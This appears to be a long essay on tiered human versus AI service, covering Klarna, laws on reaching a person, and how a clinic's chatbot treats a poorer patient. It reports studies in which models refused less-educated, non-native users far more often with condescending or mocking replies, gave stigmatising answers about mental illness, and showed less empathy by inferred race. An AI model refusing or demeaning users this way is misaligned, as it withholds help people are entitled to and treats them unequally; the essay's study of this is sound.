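Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, had cut costs by giving customer service work to AI. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said it was hiring so that customers could always talk to a human, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. But the technology site ITPro reports that he also told an audience at the London SXSW festival, "We think offering human customer service is always going to be a VIP thing," which it took to mean two tiers of service. He predicts in Semafor's *CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski’s blunt truths about Klarna’s AI-first future* that customers may pay extra for a real person.

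By February 2026 Siemiatkowski was describing a more generous approach, saying, "Everyone who wants a human connection should get it" (CX Foundation, 2026). According to Customer Experience Dive, Klarna's AI assistant would answer easy questions, while the company recruited some of its own customers to work as agents when they liked, much as people drive for Uber. Siemiatkowski still called human help a "VIP experience". That phrase is only marketing if everybody can have human help, but if customers have to pay for it, Klarna is selling something it had earlier promised to all of them.

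Charging for human service need not insult anyone, because customers can see the fee as a price rather than a judgement, as economy passengers do. An unhappy shopper can also usually go elsewhere. But a customer whose bank or insurer has made a mistake needs that particular company to fix it, and she may be stuck if she cannot pay for human service.

Advertising human service as a perk can make an unchanged basic service feel worse. A customer who gets a chatbot may assume that everyone does. From an advertisement for "24/7 dedicated human support", she learns that other customers get a person and that the company considers this a privilege. She needs both beliefs to see the chatbot as a sign of her rank, and she had neither before. This would explain the remark about advertised perks in Kragh's article on platinum customers, though the remark was a researcher's comment and not one of the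 study's listed results.

A company could avoid much of this by selling shorter waits or specialist advice while still letting every customer reach a person in the ordinary way. A public hospital has less freedom because it claims to treat patients as equals, and advertising human nurses as an upgrade would contradict that claim.

### Laws on reaching a person

Several governments have made rules about access to a person instead of leaving it to companies. Some rules cover serious decisions, and others cover customer service.

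| Rule | Who can use it | What it offers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation | People subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | Protection from such decisions, with exceptions that usually come with a right to human intervention | In force since 2018 |
| Spain's Law 10/2025 | Customers of large companies and essential services | A person on request, normally within three minutes | In force, with companies still adapting |
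| California's AB 1609 | Paying customers of companies with revenue above $500 million | A person within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | Passed, starts 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | People refused something important by an algorithm | Review by a trained person who can overturn the decision | Passed, starts in January 2027 |
| New York City's proposed rule | Customers of businesses that use automated service | The option of a person, and notice that they are dealing with a machine | Proposed in October 2026 |
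| Keep Call Centers in America Act | Customers across the United States | Immediate transfer to a person in the United States | A bill introduced in July 2025 |

Article 22 comes closest to the right to a human decision that some philosophers defend. But it covers little of the care and teaching discussed here, because a machine that teaches fractions or keeps Ruth company makes few decisions with serious effects. A company can also avoid the article by giving a human a real part in the decision.

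The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law, so that companies could rely on a fully automated decision even where a human could have made it. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft by the member states dropped the change. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on the package's AI half on 7 May, but by June the two halves had "diverged sharply", according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). In August, Elliott still described Article 22 as current law.

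Spain's *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025), published in the country's official gazette, goes further on everyday service by barring companies from using bots as their only form of customer service. Customers can ask for a person at any point, and for a supervisor if that person does not satisfy them. Companies must answer 95 percent of requests for a person in under three minutes on average, and give priority on the phone to people who are disabled or aged 65 and over.

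The law also requires customer service to be free and bars companies from earning extra income from it at customers' expense. This appears to rule out charging customers to speak to a person, though perhaps not bundling faster service with a more expensive product. The law took effect on 28 December 2025. Its preamble mentions six months to adapt, but the accounting firm KPMG (2026) says companies have twelve, until 28 December 2026.

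California's law is weaker. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) requires only a "good faith effort" to meet the time limits. Public prosecutors can seek $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but customers cannot sue under the law. For the smallest company it covers, $5,000 is 0.001 percent of annual revenue. The law also does not stop a company from selling instant access to staff while everyone else waits 15 minutes.

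CalChamber (2026), which led a coalition of businesses opposed to the bill, had argued that it would raise costs, put stress on employees and make service worse. It also objected that the bill covered free services. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called an earlier limit of five minutes too rigid. The final law allows more time and leaves out free services, including free versions of products with paid upgrades. This exemption spares companies from staffing a helpline for millions of people who pay them nothing, but it also limits the legal right to reach a person to paying customers.

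Hospitals are also exempt for patient care, appointments, billing and almost everything else connected with treatment. A Californian patient could insist on a person when a large retailer sends her the wrong item, but not when a hospital's chatbot mishandles her appointment. Spain's law applies to public services only where they have a consumer relationship with their users, so it probably does little for someone claiming benefits. In both places, the new rights mostly protect shoppers rather than the patients, pupils and claimants whom the argument about status mostly concerns.

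The federal bill combines the right to a person with trade policy. Its sponsors want to protect American jobs, according to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, so a capable agent in Manila would not satisfy it. Mitchell (2025), in *The Proposed US Bill to Mandate Human Customer Support*, reports warnings from industry analysts that the bill could create more problems than it solves. In 2024 the White House promised a simpler rule that would let bank customers reach a human by pressing one button, but Elliott found that regulators never published a proposal.

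New York City's plan addresses customer service systems that trap people, as happened to Pollick. According to Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, automated systems would have to help customers in a "reasonable and timely manner" and stop sending them back to useless menus. Companies would also have to count customers who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours, which could reveal problems the first contact didn't solve. But Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* points out that the required logs would show whether a customer reached a person, not whether that person corrected the charge or returned the call.

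It is too early to know whether the customer-service laws work. Spain's deadline has not passed, California's law has not taken effect, and New York's rule is only a proposal. Spain requires annual audits, which should show how long people wait, but waiting times will not show whether customers feel more respected.

California's law could be used to test this, because it applies according to the customer's account address and many of the companies it covers serve the whole country. Researchers could survey customers of the same company in California and Oregon before and after January, and ask how much they think the company values people like them. If ratings rose in California even among people who never asked for a human, just knowing that they could reach one would have changed what the chatbot signalled. The comparison would fail if companies found it simpler to give everyone the same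 right.

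## How a model should treat the person it serves

Once a clinic has sent Beth to the booth, the way the language model there talks to her can make her feel more or less like a second-class patient. Suppose two clinics rank Beth the same way, sending her to identical booths because she is on a cheaper plan. In one, the model explains why it recommends an X-ray and tells her how to reach a doctor. In the other, the model talks down to her by explaining nothing, because it assumes from her spelling that she wouldn't understand.

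A model can create tiers that nobody planned. If Anne and Beth both used the booth and it gave Anne fuller answers, the clinic would have two levels of service even though its managers had treated everyone alike. Neither woman would probably find out, since each sees only her own conversation. Beth could not read the difference as a ranking, which the second premise requires her to do, but she would still get worse service because of who she seemed to be.

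### Models that served some people worse

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested whether a model's answers change with the person asking. They gave three models 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 from science exams and 817 about popular misconceptions. They put a short description of the user before each question, varying the user's education, fluency in English and country of origin, and compared the answers with those the models gave without a description.

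On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers. On the science questions, the drop was clear mainly for Anthropic's Claude Opus. Overall, accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers. Unlike the other two models, Claude also refused to answer these users far more often.

| Model | Refusals with no description | Refusals for less educated, non-native users |
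|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 3.61% | Almost 11% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 1.95% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |

Out of 1,000 questions, Claude would refuse about 110 from such a user, compared with 36 from someone it knew nothing about. The researchers read Claude's refusals and judged 43.74 percent of those to less educated users condescending, patronising or mocking, compared with less than 1 percent of those to highly educated users. Some replies imitated a foreign accent. In another, Claude declined because the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", although it answered the same question correctly for other users.

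People rarely introduce themselves before asking a science question, and many of the descriptions were caricatures written by a language model. But Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that chatbots with memory can carry what they learn about someone into later conversations, so the set-up is less artificial than it looks.

A model's warmth, like its accuracy, can vary with the person it serves. In *Can AI Relate*, Gabriel, Puri and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 guess the race of people who had posted on Reddit's mental health forums, then reply to their posts. Software trained to score empathy rated replies to people GPT-4 took to be Black 2 to 15 percent lower than replies to people it took to be white or whose race it could not guess. Replies to people it took to be Asian scored 5 to 17 percent lower. Human replies on the forums also scored about 11 percent lower for Black posters than for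 white ones.

The same researchers also took 11 posts that gave no clue to the writer's race or gender and added a clue, such as "I am a 32yo Black woman". GPT-4's average empathy scores then ranged only from 0.47 to 0.55, compared with 0.53 for the original posts. So race alone may not explain the gap on real posts. The model may also be responding to differences in the problems that people in each group write about, or in how they write. Even then, someone who got a less empathetic reply because of how she writes would still be worse off.

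*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models give stigmatising answers about people with mental health conditions. The researchers wrote 72 descriptions of fictional people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary daily troubles, and asked models 14 questions about each, such as whether they would work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers about the three conditions 38 percent of the time, and the largest Llama model did so 75 percent of the time. None of the models showed stigma towards people with daily troubles. The researchers had given every model instructions based on guidelines for good therapists, which include not stigmatising clients.

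Every model answered that it was unwilling to have someone with alcohol dependence marry into the family. A model has no family, so this answer probably repeats attitudes from its training text. Moore and colleagues accept that survey answers may not match how a model treats a patient. Still, someone who drinks too much would have reason to hesitate before confiding in one of these models.

These findings may be out of date. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, and newer models may treat people more equally or fail them in other ways. But Moore and colleagues found that larger and newer models were not reliably less stigmatising than older ones, so a clinic should not assume that an upgrade has solved the problem. It could send its own booth the same symptoms in standard English and in dialect, with and without a mention of the cheaper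 plan, and have clinicians compare the replies without knowing which version each one answered.

Patients' ratings would not replace this check. In *The Pursuit of Empathy* (2025), a study of AI support for post-traumatic stress, non-white participants rated one Claude model's empathy at 3.81 on average and white participants at 3.53, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even if every group is pleased with its replies, one may be getting less help without knowing it, because nobody sees what the others received.

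### Treating every user as capable

If Beth misspells "pneumonia" when she asks whether she needs antibiotics, the model can reasonably use shorter words. It should still tell her everything it would tell Anne, including the risks of the drug and which symptoms mean she should go to hospital. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's published account of how it wants Claude to behave, asks Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short. If Beth knows that an answer is incomplete, she can look for the rest.

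Considerate acts can also be condescending. *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* (Seymour, Binns and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of offering an older person a seat on a bus, which is kind but may imply that she cannot stand. Guiding a blind person without asking is similar. A model does much the same when it defines a word nobody asked about or congratulates an adult on a good question. If the model asks Beth whether she would like to know what an X-ray shows, it leaves the choice to her.

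A model may respond to someone's background even when it isn't told what that background is. Gabriel's team checked GPT-4's guesses about 100 posts and found that the model agreed with a human reader on race 94 percent of the time, sometimes from a clue as small as a hairstyle. Significant gaps in empathy remained when GPT-4 was told not to use race, gender or age. Telling it to take them into account removed the significant gaps, but this worked less well for the other models, so designers have to test such instructions on the model they use.

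Poverty sometimes affects what a model should recommend. A model should not suggest a body wash to someone who has no shower, like Feldman's patient, but it cannot infer from his poverty how much of an explanation he can understand.

When a model forgets, it can seem indifferent, as it did to some of CareCall's users in Seoul. Sometimes forgetting is unavoidable. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published guide to how its models should behave, warns that a long conversation may exceed what the model can process, and that the user may not know which parts it can still see. If the booth has lost Beth's list of allergies, it should say so and ask again instead of guessing. A longer memory is also risky, because a stored note that she left school at 15 could affect every later answer. Patients should be able to see and delete such notes.

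The booth should also tell Beth that it cannot listen to her chest before it starts asking questions. If she asks for a doctor, it should arrange one or explain how to get one, without asking why or offering itself again. Otherwise she has to plead, which is what Wolff objected to. If no doctor is available, it should say so, since a false promise would waste her time.

A model can also talk down to people by referring them to professionals too eagerly. Gabriel and colleagues noticed that GPT-4, which had no experiences of its own to share, often acted as an adviser and told people to seek professional help. They noted that some clinicians might see this as condescending to patients. Askell and colleagues worry that a model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation would learn to care more about "covering myself" than about the person. Beth needs to know that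 she can see a doctor, but she doesn't need a reminder in every reply.

### Warmth without pretence

*Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (Lee, Suh and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies in which 192 and 202 raters judged replies written by models more empathic than replies written by humans. But *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) finds that the models' replies tend to follow a template. Beth might be touched the first time the booth's reply includes "I'm sorry you're going through this." By her third visit, she would know that everyone gets the same line, and the sympathy could feel like a poor imitation of what Anne gets from her doctor. Some students who tried an "AI" tutor also doubted whether a machine could care.

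A cold booth could be worse. If Beth types that she has been frightened all week and the booth replies by asking how long she has had symptoms, the reply will seem to confirm that nobody at the clinic cares. OpenAI treats needless coldness as a mistake. In one of its examples, a user tells the assistant that it is their favourite AI, and OpenAI counts the reply that being a favourite "doesn't mean much to me" as a violation.

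Asking users which replies they prefer will not show how warm a model should be, because people also like flattery. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* describes a 2026 study in *Science* in which people found flattering AI replies more trustworthy and became more convinced that they were right in a dispute. A booth that scored well for warmth might be telling patients what they wanted to hear.

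A model can be warm and honest if it talks about the person's situation instead of its own supposed feelings. "A month is a long time to cough, especially if you aren't sleeping" is true whoever writes it, and it responds to what the person said about losing sleep. "My heart goes out to you" could be said to anyone, and it claims a feeling the machine may not have. Askell and colleagues give the example of someone whose pet died of a preventable illness and who asks if they could have done something differently. Claude should not claim that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that the signs are clearer in hindsight and that grief shows how much the person cared.

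It is harder to decide whether a model may say that it cares. OpenAI does not want its models to pretend to have feelings, but it lets them affirm that they care about human well-being, or even say they are "rooting for you". Many people would take those words to express a feeling. Anthropic goes further and hopes that Claude will have "genuine care" for people. Whether or not a model can care, the booth is a bad place to say "I care about you", because Beth's complaint is that no person there does. The phrase also encourages her to confide in the booth as she would in a person, which is a loss according to the self-respect argument. If a nurse will read her answers that afternoon, the model can tell her so, and she will know that somebody at the clinic is paying attention.

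### "I only get you because I'm poor"

Suppose Beth types this halfway through her questions. The model has access to the clinic's rule, which sends patients on her plan to the booth and patients on some other plans to a doctor, but not to the managers' reasons for it.

The model could deny what Beth says and tell her, "That's not the case. We value all our patients equally." But Beth is largely right about how she came to be there. She was given the booth because of her plan, which she has because it was cheap. By denying this, the model would wrongly suggest that she had misunderstood her situation. It would also be vouching for the managers' attitudes, which it knows nothing about. If she later finds out how the clinic assigns patients, she will learn that the clinic ranked her and the model lied to her about it.

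A scripted apology would avoid the lie: "I'm sorry you feel that way. I understand how frustrating this must be." But Beth made a claim about the clinic, and this reply treats it as a problem with her mood. It claims an understanding that the model may not have, and it changes nothing. She could reasonably conclude that other people have said the same thing and that the clinic prepared a stock answer.

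A better reply would be: "You have me because of your plan. Patients on some other plans see a doctor first. I don't know why the clinic set it up that way. You can see a doctor too, and you don't need to give a reason. The next appointment is on Thursday, and I can send your answers ahead. Or we can carry on now and get your X-ray today."

In this reply, the model confirms what Beth noticed without defending it. Agreeing that the clinic thinks less of her might please her, but the model doesn't do so because it has no evidence about that. It gives her a choice and states the waiting time instead of discussing her worth. The reply is also short, since three paragraphs on inequality in health care would answer her remark with a lecture.

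Her health matters as much as anyone's, but if the clinic's own machine told her so, it would sound like a gentler version of the denial. Hellman would add that the clinic's rule may express that her health matters less, whatever the machine tells her.

The details have to be true of Beth's clinic. If no doctor is available to patients on her plan, the model must not offer one. If it doesn't know how the clinic assigns patients, it should say so. If the clinic has forbidden it to discuss the subject, it can say that it isn't able to, though Beth will probably guess the answer.

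The case for the third reply is based on reasoning rather than experimental evidence. Researchers could test it by showing people the same consultation with each of the three replies, then asking how honest the booth seemed and how much the clinic seemed to value Beth. People might rate the third reply as the most honest and still think badly of the clinic, because the reply admits what the clinic has done.

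### What the companies ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published standards that cover much of this. The table compares Anthropic's January 2026 document with OpenAI's from October 2025.

| | Askell and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Maintain basic dignity, and ignore a business's instructions to demean users | Treat all demographic groups equally |
| Condescension | Don't be condescending about people's ability to handle information or make decisions | Raise concerns respectfully, without becoming argumentative |
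| Disclosure | Never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks | Don't pretend to be human or to have feelings |
| Referral | Say what it cannot help with, and give emergency information when a life is at risk | Support people's ties to the wider world |

In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its guide. OpenAI's guide and Anthropic's standards describe how the companies want their models to behave, and both companies admit that the models do not always behave that way. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending refusals in a model that Anthropic released well before this version of its standards, so their findings do not show whether the standards work.

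The businesses and public bodies that deploy the models keep much of their freedom. Askell and colleagues want Claude to follow a restrictive instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it. A clinic could therefore tell Claude not to discuss how it assigns patients. It could not make Claude lie about this in ways that would harm Beth, or make Claude keep her from help she urgently needed. Claude would still tell her what it could not help with so she could look elsewhere, but the clinic decides whether she has anywhere else to go.

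OpenAI also gives developers broad latitude, partly because it trusts that "those who impose overly restrictive rules on end users will be less competitive". Competition does little for benefit claimants or for patients like Beth, who cannot easily go elsewhere, though the assumption may be fair for shopping apps. OpenAI commits to being open about the important rules behind its models' behaviour in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but only encourages other companies to do the same. Neither company's standards cover which of a clinic's patients should get the machine.

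### Good manners and unfair assignments

A model that treats Beth impeccably removes the insult of being talked down to, but she is still in the booth because of her plan. Similarly, a courteous receptionist would not make a segregated clinic fair. People can apparently distinguish how a machine treats them from how the institution behind it does, since participants in the brainstorming experiment by Jago and colleagues came to trust the algorithm but still felt less respected by the company.

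Good manners may also hide the problem. Merely describing a chatbot more flatteringly made platinum customers dislike it less. If a charming booth has the same effect on Beth, she may stop objecting to a rule that is just as unfair as before. That doesn't justify making the booth rude, because she would be treated worse and still be no more able to change the rule.

The clinic could instead have the model offer to pass on Beth's own words about being poor as a complaint about how the clinic assigns patients. Managers could count these complaints separately from ratings of the conversation. If they looked only at the ratings, they would see that the booth was popular and have no reason to ask why Anne never has to use it.
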